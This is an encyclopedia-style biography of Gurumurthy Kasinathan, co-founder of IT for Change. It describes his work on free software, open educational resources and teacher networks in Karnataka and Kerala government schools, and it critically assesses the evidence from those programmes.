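# Gurumurthy Kasinathan, IT for Change and public digital education in India

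## From corporate software to co-founding IT for Change

Gurumurthy Kasinathan is a co-founder of IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru, in the Indian state of Karnataka. He is now its Director and Lead – Public EdTech, and heads its education work, which includes research, school projects, curriculum design and policy advocacy. "Public EdTech" is his term for digital education technology that is publicly owned and openly licensed, so that schools and teachers can copy, change and share it. From 2011 to 2016, IT for Change and Karnataka's education department ran the Subject Teacher Forum, a training programme for government high school teachers.

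He worked in business before he worked with schools. IT for Change says he has over 35 years of experience, and the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a New York network that promotes cooperatively owned online platforms, says he spent fifteen years working in companies and five in government. Most of what follows about his early career comes from short biographies like these, which he or his colleagues presumably supplied. They do not list his degrees or the dates of his corporate jobs.

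### Companies, a foundation and a government office

IT for Change's *Directors*, a staff page from 2017 or later, lists his early employers as Oracle Financial Services and A.F. Ferguson Management Consultancy Services. The page gives his jobs in reverse order, so he probably worked at Ferguson first. He designed and managed international software projects for them. Oracle Financial Services sold software to banks and was called i-flex solutions before Oracle took it over. According to the Consortium, he led multi-country projects there and has international experience in 30 countries, half of them in Africa.

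The older staff page credits him with 28 years of work and the current one with more than 35, so he probably started around 1990. His fifteen corporate years would then have ended around 2005, which roughly fits the one firm date available, June 2004, when he joined the Policy Planning Unit of Karnataka's education department. He gave that date in a footnote to *on the send-off of Sri Jayakumar, Director DSERT at Kaveri Hall* (2016), a tribute to a departing official that he signed "Gurumurthy K".

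He joined the Unit on deputation, lent to the government by his employer, the Azim Premji Foundation. The Foundation is a non-profit that Mishra's *We intend training people to make policy decisions* described as funded by Azim Premji, chairman of the software company Wipro. According to its *Our Presence*, the Foundation began work in Karnataka in 2001, and its main programmes there have included computer-aided learning and training for education leaders. Kasinathan stayed with the Unit until 2008, about four years in all, so the Consortium's "five in government" seems to be rounded up.

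The Unit worked on school administration, and in particular on the people responsible for it. Karnataka Open Educational Resources' *Management Development Program 2006 Karnataka* describes one of the Unit's projects, which was based on the premise that weak leadership and management among officials held government schools back. Senior officers took a course in two parts: a programme on personal and group effectiveness, and a technical programme on finance, policy and strategy, taught by the management department of the Indian Institute of Science. Each part took ten classroom days, and the officers also carried out a project to practise what they had learned. The Unit wanted officers from the districts and from blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, to train their colleagues, so their technical course ran to 36 classroom days, with projects spread over about three months.

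The description does not mention Kasinathan, and his part in the programme is unclear. But the programme took place midway through his deputation, and its subject, education leadership and management, was one of two he later taught at university.

The Unit came out of a World Bank programme, according to the Consortium, which does not name the programme. It may have been the Karnataka Economic Restructuring Program, a set of loans tied to fiscal and administrative reform. In a written answer to the Parliament of India, the minister of state for finance, Gingee N. Ramachandran, put its two loans at US$150 million and US$100 million. The programme covered schooling, since the Bank commissioned a study of the state's education spending under it. But the World Bank's *Project Agreement* (2001) never mentions a policy planning unit. Its schedule of reforms covers budget deficits, procurement law,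 public access to government documents, fewer transfers of civil servants and a policy of selling, closing or restructuring public enterprises. The District Primary Education Program, which was also externally funded, was running in Karnataka too, and the Unit could as easily have come from that. If the restructuring loans were the source, Kasinathan's time in government began inside a reform package that favoured privatisation, which is quite different from what he argues now.

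### The founding of IT for Change

Kasinathan helped to found IT for Change before he worked in government. According to IT for Change, its founders set it up in 2000 as a not-for-profit society under Karnataka's law on societies, and the charity directory Give's *IT for Change* lists a matching registration number, 301/2000-2001. Given the chronology above, he was probably still working in corporate software at the time, and he was on secondment from the Foundation to the state until 2008. The biographies do not give the date when he began working full-time at IT for Change.

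The sources also differ on what to call him. The Consortium, Digitally Connected (a network on young people and digital media) and IT for Change's own older directors' page call him "founder". A later staff list, IT for Change's *ITfC Team*, has "one of the founders", and the current page has "co-founder". "Co-founder" is safer because he was not alone. IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team* describes Anita Gurumurthy, the executive director, as a founding member. (Gurumurthy is Kasinathan's given name, and colleagues shorten it to Guru.) It is less clear whether Parminder Jeet Singh was a founder. He once shared the title of executive director with her and was closely involved in setting up the organisation's field centre, but his biography does not call him a founder. He is not on the current leadership list.

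The three directors divided the work by subject. Anita Gurumurthy led research on the digital economy and society, with an emphasis on governance, democracy and gender. Singh handled internet governance and the reform of public administration, and for many years ran the field centre, Prakriye, which works with rural communities. Kasinathan was responsible for education. These divisions were not strict, at least early on. Digitally Connected describes him as also promoting "public software" to Indian government bodies and working on how officials should use the internet to publish information that citizens have a right to see. His job title has since narrowed from "Director" to "Director and Lead – Education and Technology" and then to the present one.

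IT for Change says its goal is for digital technology to make society fairer and more equal and to strengthen people's rights. It opposes both a "techno-utopic" faith in the tools and the belief that markets should supply them, which it finds in most projects bringing technology to poor countries. It tries to change how people discuss the subject, presses for policies, and builds working models on the ground. In *Gurumurthy Kasinathan*, a short statement on the Consortium's site, Kasinathan wrote that the mission in education is to reclaim public education by also reclaiming public technology.

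IT for Change is tiny compared with the companies it criticises. According to Give, its total income was about 42 million rupees for 2021, 62 million for 2022 and 75 million for 2023. Give does not separate education from the rest. IT for Change holds special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council, a form of accreditation for non-governmental organisations.

### Who runs government schools in Karnataka

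State governments run most of India's public schools, and Kasinathan's projects have depended on the government of Karnataka. The state has 49,300 government schools, according to the journalist Reshma Ravishanker. Private schools are either "aided", with teachers paid by the state, or unaided, funded by fees and other private money. The central government contributes a smaller share of the money than the states do. *Karnataka* (Bashir 2002), the World Bank study of education spending, found that central funds still strongly influenced which new programmes the state took up, especially in elementary schools.

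Sajitha Bashir's study also gives a good picture of the schools shortly before Kasinathan arrived in the department. Bashir later led education research at IT for Change. About 92 percent of children aged six to ten attended school in 2001, but only 65 percent of those who entered class 1 reached class 7. Fewer than half of those who sat the public examination at the end of class 10 passed at the first attempt. Salaries took between 92 and 99 percent of public spending, depending on the part of the system. Bashir wanted to increase the remainder, at most eight percent, which had to cover textbooks, training and everything else, including computers and software.

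An old, undated organisation chart from the Department of Public Instruction shows the minister for primary and secondary education at the top, followed by a principal secretary, the Commissioner for Public Instruction, and then the directors of the separate branches. One branch is DSERT, the Department of State Educational Research and Training. The Policy Planning Unit was part of DSERT when Kasinathan joined the unit, and he stayed with it when it later moved up to the Commissioner's office.

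The Karnataka page of DIKSHA, India's national online platform for school lessons, describes DSERT as the academic authority for every school that follows the state curriculum. According to its own overview, reproduced in *Project Description*, DSERT began as a small institute that opened in the northern town of Dharwad in 1964 and merged with several other units in Bangalore in 1975. It designs training courses for serving teachers and manages the colleges that prepare new ones. It does much of this through the District Institutes of Education and Training, or DIETs, which take its programmes to teachers across the state. An outside organisation that wants to train government teachers in large numbers therefore needs DSERT's agreement and, in practice, the goodwill of the DIETs.

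In 2025, a state education commission proposed making DSERT an autonomous council, according to Careers360's *Karnataka Education Policy Commission seeks 30% budget, curriculum reforms without NCERT books*. The central government's list of state bodies, the Department of School Education and Literacy's *Karnataka*, already uses the new name, State Council of Educational Research and Training.

In a 2016 tribute to S. Jayakumar, the outgoing director of DSERT, Kasinathan wrote that Jayakumar settled problems with the Subject Teacher Forum in one day when they would normally have taken several visits over days or weeks. Sometimes he insisted that Kasinathan stay in the room until the letters and file notes were done. District institutes (DIETs) could come to see the state office as a distant inspector that offered punitive monitoring and little help. Jayakumar responded with a programme called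 Spandana, in which the DSERT team travelled by bus, often overnight, until they had visited every DIET, many of them more than once. He left after about a year and a half. Kasinathan argued that no leader can plan serious academic change in so short a time and backed a minimum tenure of three years. He also complained that handovers between officials seldom lasted more than a day, when a useful one would need at least a week.

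Kasinathan wrote this as a farewell tribute while his organisation was DSERT's partner, so the praise needs discounting. The complaints are more useful because he had little to gain from them, and frequent transfers were a known problem that the state had already promised the World Bank in 2001 to reduce. Transfers also matter for his later work, since a programme that depends on one sympathetic director can falter when that director leaves.

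Kasinathan also meant the tribute to serve as teaching material. He was then visiting faculty at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, where he taught two courses on the master's programme in education, first in Mumbai and later in Hyderabad: "Education Leadership and Management" and "ICT and Education" (ICT stands for information and communication technology). He explained that he had found little writing on school leadership that drew on Indian practice, and hoped his reflections on Jayakumar might help fill the gap. IT for Change's current biography describes the teaching in the past tense.

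### EdTech, free software and open materials

Three terms recur throughout Kasinathan's work since then. EdTech is the broadest, covering devices, software, lesson content and the data that pupils and teachers generate. It need not be commercial. In 2000, the year IT for Change began, Karnataka decided to introduce information technology in its schools. The state now prints codes in its textbooks that open digital lessons on DIKSHA, and users had scanned them 2.5 million times by November 2019.

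Free and open-source software (FOSS) has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. "Free" refers to these freedoms, not to price, although much of the software also costs nothing. The freedom to change a program matters most when the original isn't in its users' language. One IT for Change staff member has helped to translate Moodle, a program for running online courses, into Kannada, the main language of Karnataka. Another sets up customised versions of the free operating system Ubuntu for schools and colleges.

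Open educational resources (OER) apply a similar idea to teaching materials. They are texts, pictures, videos or exercises that are in the public domain or carry a licence allowing anyone to use, adapt and redistribute them for free.

A biology teacher in a rural government high school might have a few computers and a digital lesson on how plants make food. The computers, the program that displays the lesson, the lesson and the record of pupils' answers are all EdTech. If the program is FOSS, she can install it on every computer, and a colleague who can code may fix what does not work. If the lesson is an OER, she can translate it into Kannada, replace the drawing of an oak with one of a local neem tree, and send her version to the next school. If the program is proprietary and the lesson is closed, she can do only what the supplier's licence permits, and she would probably have to ask the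 supplier before changing the drawing.

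## Teacher networks and open teaching materials in Karnataka, 2009 to 2017

In a long paper in May 2009 and a policy brief that August, Kasinathan compared two ways of putting computers into government high schools. Karnataka and most other states paid companies to do it, while neighbouring Kerala used its own teachers. He concluded that Kerala's way was better, and two years later he had the chance to try part of it in Karnataka.

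### Outsourced labs and Kerala's alternative

States called the outsourced arrangement BOOT, for "build, own, operate, transfer". In *Computer Learning Programs in Schools*, Kasinathan (2009) explains how it worked. The state invited bids, usually took the cheapest, and provided a room with furniture and power. The company installed the computers, sent an instructor to each school to teach the pupils, and collected a fixed payment every month or quarter. After a set number of years, the state took over the equipment. Karnataka spent 2.1 billion rupees over five years from 2001 on Mahiti Sindhu, its first large scheme of this kind.

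Kasinathan thought the low bids caused much of the damage. Instructors earned 2,000 to 5,000 rupees a month, far less than a teacher, and few had any background in education. One company left out audio cards because the tender had not listed them. Regular teachers treated the computer classes as somebody else's job. The companies also decided what pupils learned, mostly office software, without the reviews a new textbook would go through. He called this "creeping privatization". He also warned of what people now call vendor lock-in, dependence on a supplier whose product is expensive or impractical to replace.

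Some of his evidence came from his former employer, the Azim Premji Foundation, which had taken its computer-aided learning programme to more than 14,000 schools in 12 states. A review found that the programme was not working at all in over half of the schools that had it. Because the Foundation is a non-profit, this failure is stronger evidence against leaving teachers out than against involving companies.

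Kerala's programme, IT@School, reached 1.6 million pupils a year in 2,738 high schools. It began conventionally in 2002, with a training course from Intel and software from Microsoft. A teachers' union and local FOSS enthusiasts protested, and the education department changed its approach. Ten leading trainers taught 200 master trainers, who taught the state's teachers. Kasinathan writes in *Technology in School Education*, a web version of the policy brief, that each teacher got ten days of training in the first year and two to five days in every later year. Teachers installed the software themselves. Mobile repair teams visited the schools and stripped dead computers for parts.

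The department also made its own version of Debian, a free operating system, with menus in Malayalam, the state's language, and programs for chemistry, geometry and other subjects. Rahul De', a professor at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, estimated that FOSS had saved Kerala around 500 million rupees.

Kasinathan based his case on this comparison of design and cost, and on interviews with teachers and pupils. He gave no test scores. In the brief he was suitably cautious, writing that Kerala's educational outcomes "appear superior", but other versions made stronger claims. IT for Change's report credited Kerala with "better learning outcomes", according to The Hindu's *Better results from IT@School* (2009), and on the web page for its *Policy brief*, IT for Change wrote that the research demonstrated "the superiority of integrated models". The evidence supports the narrower claim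 that Kerala's teachers used and looked after the computers, while Karnataka's mostly did not.

Kerala also had advantages that another state could not easily copy. In the long paper, Kasinathan listed well-staffed schools and training institutes, high literacy, better electricity supply, a network of village computer centres, and a left-wing government that liked FOSS. The web version of the brief omits these advantages. One reader of that version thought the problem was how Karnataka had run its scheme rather than who ran it. Another proposed that companies handle the equipment while educators keep control of the teaching.

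The best outside check on the Karnataka half of the comparison came six years later, when NCERT, the national curriculum council, surveyed 184 high schools with labs run by the company Educomp. More than 70 percent reported working systems, according to NCERT's *Third Party Evaluation of ICT@Schools Scheme in Karnataka* (2015), but the evaluators found a working internet connection in only 19 schools. Half of the subject teachers had no computer training, and only a third of the pupils said they could operate a computer. The evaluators sampled schools where the programme was "in full swing", so the typical school was probably worse off.

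Like Kasinathan, they thought outsourcing had weakened the schools' sense of ownership. They wanted head teachers to become parties to the service contract, but did not recommend ending outsourcing. This position is closer to the middle path than to Kerala's approach.

According to IT for Change's *PPP Models in IT programs in schools*, a central government draft on public-private partnerships recommended BOOT for running whole schools and cited the computer programmes as a model. IT for Change submitted the Kerala comparison in response.

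### The Subject Teacher Forum

Karnataka adopted only part of Kerala's model. Companies kept the labs, and the Subject Teacher Forum, which began in June 2011, added training for regular teachers. UNICEF and a central government scheme for secondary education paid for the forum, according to Kasinathan. DSERT managed it with the district institutes (DIETs), which provided the computer labs for the workshops. IT for Change was the "resource institution", according to Karnataka Open Educational Resources' *Subject Teacher Forum*, and trained the first trainers.

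In a note on the Karnataka Open Educational Resources site, the state director of the central scheme wrote that the department wanted an online network because teachers need to learn from colleagues all year round, but distance and classroom duties make it hard for them to meet.

IT for Change's *Reflections from the Subject Teacher Forum* describes how the training was passed on in stages. IT for Change taught a group of teachers to be state resource persons. They trained master resource persons for each district, who then trained their colleagues. Training passed on this way often loses something at each stage. Kasinathan was more hopeful because he had watched the Policy Planning Unit's management course spread in the same way and had written an unpublished monograph on it. He thought the later rounds were often better, since officials replaced the management jargon with examples from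 schools.

In September 2014, mathematics teachers attended a six-day workshop at the DIET for urban Bangalore. The handouts in Karnataka Open Educational Resources' *STF Mathematics 2014-15* start with basic computer use, the Ubuntu operating system and the internet. Teachers then opened email accounts, joined the mailing list, drew mind maps in Freemind and edited pictures in GIMP. The mathematics part was mainly GeoGebra, a free program for drawing figures and graphs that change as the user drags a point. Teachers also learned to build their own library of web resources. The district workshops that followed had much the same content and included teachers from schools in the third phase of the outsourced lab scheme, according to Karnataka Open Educational Resources' *Cascade District Workshops for Mathematics 2014-15*.

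Kasinathan and his colleague Sriranjani Ranganathan write in their 2017 study, *Teacher professional learning communities*, that each member of the forum was due five days of training a year. For the smaller group in that study, IT for Change put Ubuntu and more than 3,000 free software packages on a DVD called Kalpavriksha. It charged a little under two US dollars for the DVD, partly to teach what "free" means in "free software". Some teachers passed copies on to colleagues.

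A DSERT officer told the two researchers that the department had once handed out bicycles without teaching anyone to ride, but that teachers were now learning to ride and many were buying their own.

Between workshops, teachers used the mailing lists to ask for materials, share them and argue about education. The lists ran on Google Groups, and teachers joined with Gmail accounts. The programme taught FOSS as a matter of principle but relied on Google's free services for its daily communication.

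Reports of the forum's size vary because they cover different groups. The figure of about 20,000 is for everyone trained from 2011 to 2016: roughly 1,400 master resource persons, 100 head teachers and the 18,500 colleagues they taught, according to IT for Change's *Subject Teacher Forum*. The figure of about 12,800 is only for members of the mathematics, science and social science lists. *Teacher Professional Learning Communities* (Kasinathan and Ranganathan, 2016), a set of slides on the same research, reports that about 9,500 of them were on the joint mathematics and science list. The forum had 22,000 of the state's 37,000 government teachers as members when the English, Hindi and Kannada lists are included, according to The Times of India's *Google groups help 22k govt school teachers to learn, share, innovate* (2016).

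Most of this growth came late. IT for Change's *Professional Learning Communities through the Subject Teacher Forum* reports that the master trainers had reached only about 6,000 colleagues after about four years, which means that many teachers can have spent no more than a year or two in the forum. The only outside figure comes from NCERT, whose evaluators found that 29 percent of the subject teachers in their sample had taken the training. Membership also did not guarantee activity. The 67 participants in the 2017 study made up about half a percent of the three lists' members but sent nearly a tenth of the roughly 75,000 emails.

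### The wiki and its science videos

DSERT had revised the textbooks for classes 8 to 10, and teachers wanted material to go with them. In July 2013 DSERT and IT for Change started the Karnataka Open Educational Resources (KOER) wiki, in English and Kannada, on the software that runs Wikipedia. Small teams of teachers each built a page on one topic, such as light or circles. The project's *Brief note on KOER* describes a page template with places for a concept map, learning outlines, notes for the teacher, activities, assessment and project ideas.

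The science participants in the study had the clearest success. They wanted teachers to use the school laboratory more, so they made 25 videos in Kannada from scratch, demonstrating science concepts. The Kannada wiki hosted such material under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit the makers and share their own version on the same terms. The videos then became the core material for a state-wide training programme. Kasinathan and Ranganathan do not examine how the videos were used in classrooms, and list teachers' use of the materials as a subject for later research.

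Participants also adapted materials, on a smaller scale. A participant at an Urdu-medium school translated some of the other participants' mathematics materials into Urdu and shared them on the mailing list.

By the end of September 2015 the wiki had over 4,400 pages in English and 3,000 in Kannada. Kasinathan and Ranganathan contrast this with Wikipedia, which then had about one Kannada article for every 300 in English. The comparison overstates the wiki's achievement, since people all over the world write the English Wikipedia. Still, the 3,000 Kannada pages were a real addition for teachers who had little beyond the textbook.

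The wiki did not become the self-sustaining project its organisers had hoped for. Teachers found the software difficult, many had poor connections or power cuts, and they made most of their edits on workshop days. IT for Change's staff moved material from the mailing lists to the wiki. The organisers had also expected teachers to keep revising one another's work, but in a sample of 163 resources that teachers emailed to the mathematics and science list, only five were revisions or remixes. Another 102 were the teachers' own and 56 came from elsewhere. Only 16 of the 163 carried an explicit open licence. Teachers seem to have assumed that anything they shared with colleagues was free to use.

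Exam question papers were among the most viewed pages, and some participants complained that these only reinforced the old way of teaching. The *Brief note* describes the wiki's resources as peer reviewed, but Kasinathan and Ranganathan acknowledge that only a very small sample had been formally checked.

### What the 2017 study measured

The study was action research, meaning the researchers ran the programme they were studying. From June 2013 to December 2015 they worked with 62 teachers and five teacher educators, of whom 26 were in mathematics, 18 in science and 23 in social science. They held 19 workshops, each for a single subject, and ten group discussions. They also gave a questionnaire to the participants and to a comparison group of 124 government high school teachers from urban Bengaluru and the poor, rural district of Yadgir who had not been in the forum. They could use 105 of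 the comparison group's responses.

| Teachers who said they | Participants (67) | Comparison group (105) |
|---|---|---|
| used a computer | 93% | 11% |
| used the internet | 91% | 11% |
| used computers to prepare or teach lessons | 64% | 0% |
| created teaching materials | 88% | 59% |
| shared teaching materials | 97% | 65% |
| created materials with other teachers | 75% | 6% |
| would let others revise their materials | 81% | 8% |
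| knew about copyright | 67% | 18% |

The programme probably accounts for only part of these big gaps. The DIETs picked the participants using criteria set by DSERT: taking part in the forum, knowing the subject and having basic familiarity with digital technology. Two-thirds of the participants had used computers since before the forum began, against 4 percent of the comparison group. Kasinathan and Ranganathan point out that more than half of the remaining non-users among the participants (six of eleven) took up computers during the first year of the wiki project, compared with 8 percent (eight of 101) in the comparison group, but eleven people is a small sample.

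The researchers had no baseline, because the workshops started six months before the research did. They gave out the questionnaire in mid-2014, so it could not cover the last year of workshops. The two groups were similar in age, qualifications, experience and subject, but three-quarters of the participants were men and three-quarters of the comparison group were women. Kasinathan and Ranganathan ask readers to keep this in mind.

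Blank answers exaggerate some of the differences. In the comparison group, 78 percent skipped the question about letting others revise their materials, and the table counts them as not agreeing, which gives a figure of 8 percent. Among those who answered, about a third were willing, still far below the 90 percent of participants.

Two other results look like mistakes. The study gives computer ownership as 84 percent among participants and 21 percent in the comparison group, but those percentages are correct only if the group sizes are swapped. The correct figures are probably 79 and 16 percent. The figures for contact with teachers in other districts seem to have the same problem. Neither mistake changes which group has the higher figure.

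The study did not measure pupils' learning. It also did not set out to measure changes in teaching, because the researchers thought two years was too short to expect any. They offer anecdotes about history teachers who shared videos of pupils acting out historical events, and about a teacher who recorded an online lesson for a classroom without internet. In group discussions, participants also spoke of a growing sense of agency. Teacher agency, a teacher's power to decide what to teach, how, and with which tools, became central to Kasinathan's later arguments.

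The researchers were also evaluating their own work, and outside assessments came from a small group of people. Rajaram Sharma, a retired joint director of the NCERT institute that evaluated the labs, wrote a separate case study of the forum and reviewed the 2017 study before publication.

So the study is good evidence that a selected group of government teachers, with workshops and working computers, could make and share materials using FOSS. This matters because the outsourced model was based on the assumption that teachers could not or would not learn. The study's larger recommendation, that other states adopt the same approach, has only weak support from this evidence.

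### Committees, and the forum after 2016

Kasinathan also convened the committee for the ICT course in Karnataka's diploma in elementary education, a qualification for teaching younger children, and sat on state and national committees on teacher education. Ranganathan, not Kasinathan, was in the core group for the 2013 national ICT curriculum.

By 2016, a review mission from the central education ministry had called the forum's way of creating resources a national best practice, according to IT for Change's *Research on Open Educational Resources for Development (ROER4D)*. In March 2016 the ministry invited Kasinathan to present the work at a conference. He wrote afterwards that officials from Nagaland, Sikkim and Andhra Pradesh were interested in something similar, and that Assam and Telangana already had plans.

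In Karnataka, though, IT for Change's work with the department on the forum ended in 2016. The reason is unclear. Jayakumar, the sympathetic DSERT director, left the same year, but that may be a coincidence.

Kasinathan's organisation kept studying the mailing lists and presented another paper on them at a national conference in Ajmer in November 2017, according to IT for Change's *Collaborative OER adoption by a Professional Learning Community*. The organisation's training continued on a much smaller scale. In 2019-20 it was teaching GeoGebra to mathematics teachers in a single block of south Bangalore, according to Karnataka Open Educational Resources' *Teachers Community of Learning Bangalore South Block 3 Maths Workshop 2*. The mailing lists and the wiki outlasted the state-wide training and were still in use when the pandemic closed the schools.

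## School programmes and public campaigning, 2018 to 2026

Since the Subject Teacher Forum, Kasinathan's team seems to have run only much smaller programmes in Karnataka. The team worked mostly in and around Bengaluru and Mysuru, often with money from companies or their foundations. His colleagues wrote most of the reports on these programmes and probably did most of the daily work. Kasinathan is a named author of two studies of government programmes in Kerala and a series of newspaper articles.

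### Training and classroom work in Karnataka

The GeoGebra workshops in south Bangalore were part of a programme called Teachers' Communities of Learning. Cognizant Foundation, the software company's charity, paid for it. The Centre for Social Initiative & Management (CSIM), an outside organisation in Chennai, evaluated the programme's work from May 2018 to April 2021 in its *Social Impact Assessment Report*. According to IT for Change, Kasinathan's syllabus committee also drew on the programme when it revised the ICT paper for the elementary teaching diploma.

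Kotak Mahindra Bank funded a year of training for serving and student teachers from April 2022. *Transforming School Education Through ICT Integration*, ImpactDash's assessment for the bank, reports that the training involved more than 2,900 teachers and 1,000 open resources. Of the 62 serving teachers ImpactDash surveyed, 85 percent said they had brought tools such as GeoGebra into their teaching, and 77 percent said their pupils took part more.

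Although ImpactDash is an outside firm, its evidence is weak. It surveyed no untrained teachers for comparison, did not verify what the bank and IT for Change told it, and reached fewer than the 93 serving teachers it had hoped for. Every participant was confident of continuing to use the tools, so the respondents were probably the keenest teachers.

Two other programmes followed Universal Design for Learning, a framework for planning lessons so that pupils with different abilities can all take part. Technology Integration for Inclusive Education (TIIE) was for grades 6 to 9 in government and aided schools in Bengaluru, and focused particularly on pupils with mild learning difficulties. Technology Integration for Equitable Education (TIEE) was for grades 5 to 7 in Bengaluru South and Mysuru.

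IT for Change's *Breaking Barriers* dates TIIE from April 2022 to June 2025. That period probably covers both programmes, since TIEE ended in the same month and had a one-year pilot before its two main years. TIIE may well have been the pilot. Staff held weekly sessions in higher primary schools and camps in high schools, and assessed pupils at the start and the end. IT for Change reports significant improvement in mathematics and languages, but its summary doesn't give the scores, the number of schools or the funder. It also mentions no comparison group, which matters because most children improve over a school year anyway.

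Cognizant Foundation funded TIEE from July 2023 to June 2025, according to IT for Change's *Technology Integration for Equitable Education* (2025). Staff worked intensively with 220 pupils in seven schools, six in one block of Bengaluru South and one near Mysuru. They usually began by demonstrating a digital tool, such as a fractions model from PhET, a free collection of interactive simulations. Then they planned and taught lessons with the teacher until the teacher could manage alone. Staff also held 25 workshops for 601 teachers, and others for head teachers and for the officials who support clusters of neighbouring schools.

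At Hootagalli, the school near Mysuru, much of the donated equipment had sat in storage since the pandemic. Staff set up a lab of 18 computers with free software, and a senior teacher later started using the tools with other classes.

IT for Change also reports indirect work in 55 schools with 30,090 pupils. The plan was to train 550 teachers and reach 27,500 pupils, exactly 50 per teacher. The final figures have almost the same ratio, so the number of pupils is probably an estimate.

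The programme team itself wrote the TIEE report, using feedback and its own observations, without test scores or a comparison group. The testimonials also need some care, because the same pupil's remarks appear once under Hootagalli and once under Byrasandra, a school in Bengaluru.

The team openly acknowledged difficulties. Some teachers feared they would damage the equipment, and staff had to explain to schools that they had not come to fill in for missing teachers. In the WhatsApp groups, teachers reported on their lessons but rarely discussed teaching in depth, so the online community the forum had tried to build was evidently still hard to create.

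### Audio stories with DSERT

The team resumed working with DSERT through KLEAP, a training programme for language teachers. It started in 2023-24 at four government Colleges of Teacher Education, one in each of the state's academic divisions. DSERT had already set up language centres at these colleges. Teachers learned to narrate and record stories and edit them in Audacity, a free sound editor. They made over 200 stories in Kannada, English, Urdu and Marathi, according to IT for Change's *Integrating Digital Story-Based Pedagogy in Language Education across Karnataka*.

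A third kind of workshop covered how to use the stories in class. A teacher might ask questions before playing a story, pause it so that pupils can guess what happens next, and hold a discussion afterwards. Teachers can download stories from a collection called Kathe Khajane ("Treasure of Stories") through AntennaPod, a free podcast app, and play them offline.

Vivek Nair, Anusha Sharma and Marzia Ibrahim wrote the 2025 impact assessment, according to IT for Change's *Education publications*. This internal evaluation used feedback forms, a later survey and interviews. In IT for Change's *Monitoring and Evaluation Report on Language Education through Audio-Story based Pedagogy Program*, teachers describe pupils who listened more attentively and asked to hear stories again. One teacher, Nusrat Shaheen, had made a story corner with 15 to 20 stories, but thought it was too early to measure the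 full effect. Another, Hanumayya, could not keep using the stories regularly because of syllabus pressure and quiet speakers.

The assessment does not name the funder or say how many teachers were surveyed, and it has no pupil tests or comparison group, so readers cannot tell whether Shaheen or Hanumayya was more typical. The stories are a more certain result, because other teachers can use them whatever happened in those classrooms.

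### The English lab in Kerala

Kasinathan had admired Kerala's approach since 2009, and in 2022 he got the chance to help evaluate one of its newer programmes, the E-Language Lab. Kerala Infrastructure and Technology for Education (KITE), the state body that succeeded IT@School, built and ran the lab, which it launched that March to improve pupils' English. Kasinathan says the lab reached about 14,000 schools in 2022-23.

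The lab runs on Moodle. One computer in the school acts as the server and the others connect to it over a local network, so the lab needs no internet connection or special hardware and does not share pupils' personal data. An earlier version, which KITE piloted in 2019, lacked these advantages. Because Moodle is FOSS, the state also avoids vendor lock-in and the cost of proprietary language labs.

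Four levels of ten stories each cover classes 1 to 8. A child listens to a story, reads it, answers questions and records herself speaking, and the teacher can give feedback. Few schools had enough computers for every child to do this alone. One teacher played the story to the whole class at the start of the week and then asked five pupils a day to stay behind for the activities.

The content was less open in practice than the software because a central team produced it. Padma Shree, Kasinathan and colleagues (2023) recommended in *KITE E-Language Lab End-line Study Report* that teachers and pupils also create stories, and that districts help select the stories. One head teacher wanted more characters with local names.

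IT for Change carried out the study with the Regional Institute of English South India (RIESI), and Kasinathan was one of its two co-ordinators. In August 2022 they assessed 541 pupils in 36 schools, six of which were not going to use the lab that year. According to RIESI and IT for Change's *E-cube English Language Lab Baseline Study Report* (2022), only 14 percent of class 3 pupils could read a text fluently and 9 percent could describe a picture in simple sentences. The researchers returned in February and March 2023 and assessed 439 pupils in 18 of the schools, including three without the lab.

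The study found improvement in most skills, especially listening, writing and describing pictures. In one school in Kasargod district that used the lab at least weekly, the share of class 3 pupils who could remember most or all of a story rose from 17 to 75 percent. The study sampled about eight pupils from each class, so this was probably a rise from one child out of six to six out of eight. The comparison schools did not always do worse. In Ernakulam district, class 3 pupils without the lab were better at speaking about a picture.

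The evidence that the lab caused the gains is weak. KITE's district offices chose the schools, and there was only one comparison school per district at the end. Teachers and KITE's trainers assessed some of the pupils in the first round, but the researchers assessed all of them in the second, so the marking may have changed. IT for Change's *Impact Study of KITE E-Cube English Language Lab* calls the study "third-party", which overstates its independence because KITE was also a research partner.

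Schools also used the lab very little. Nine of the 15 said they held a session at least once a week, but only four had finished more than five stories with any class. Some of the reported gains look too large for so little use. In Kollam district, class 7 writing improved by 167 percent, although the lab sessions included very little writing. Padma Shree and colleagues acknowledge that other school activities could have contributed.

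In the study's mid-year survey, 75 percent of 595 responses reported challenges in using the lab. Only one of the 15 schools had more than 20 computers for the lab, and teachers often could not connect the stories to the textbook. Kerala continued with the lab despite these problems, and KITE launched a Hindi version in October 2025, according to ThePrint's *KITE develops new E-Cube Hindi Language Lab*.

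Kasinathan also co-wrote a UNICEF and KITE study of Little KITEs, a technology programme that Kerala started in 2,173 high schools in 2018. Radhakrishnan, George and Kasinathan conclude in *Empowering Adolescents with Future-Ready Skills* that the programme moved pupils beyond using software to independent work in robotics and AI.

### An AI tool for spoken English

The Kerala study had suggested that AI might help teachers assess each pupil. By 2024 IT for Change had a prototype for spoken English, which is hard to assess in a large class because the teacher has to listen to every child separately. The software was meant to help with oral assessment, recommend next steps and track each pupil's progress, according to IT for Change's *Open Decentralized AI-based Assessments for English language teachers in government schools*.

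The team later used an AI tool of this kind, probably the same one, at the Byrasandra school during TIEE. Pupils with different home languages listened to stories, acted out new words and worked in groups. Afterwards each child did two speaking exercises, which staff recorded with a phone app. The AI assessment used these recordings and was supposed to show the teacher which words each child used, how they built sentences and where they needed help.

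Staff and teachers noticed that shy children began to speak more. The storytelling, group work and use of several languages could explain this without any AI. IT for Change says the AI part has "promising potential" but does not report how many children took part or how often the software's results matched a teacher's assessment. The second figure matters because software that misinterprets a child's accent could report a vocabulary problem the child does not have.

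### Campaigning on schools

Kasinathan had spent years promoting technology in education, but during the pandemic he campaigned to reopen schools through the National Coalition on the Education Emergency, which he co-founded. A parent in Gulbarga Colony, a community of migrant families in Bengaluru, later told the TIEE team that learning at home was difficult partly because the parents had not been to school themselves and so had never sat with their children while they read.

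In 2023, Kasinathan wrote about Karnataka's plan for common examinations in grades 5 and 8, which a schools' association had appealed against. According to IT for Change, he argued that teachers would "teach to the test" instead of teaching the learner. The worry is reasonable, but a state can also use common examinations to find where pupils are falling behind, and most of his team's programmes have produced no comparable evidence.

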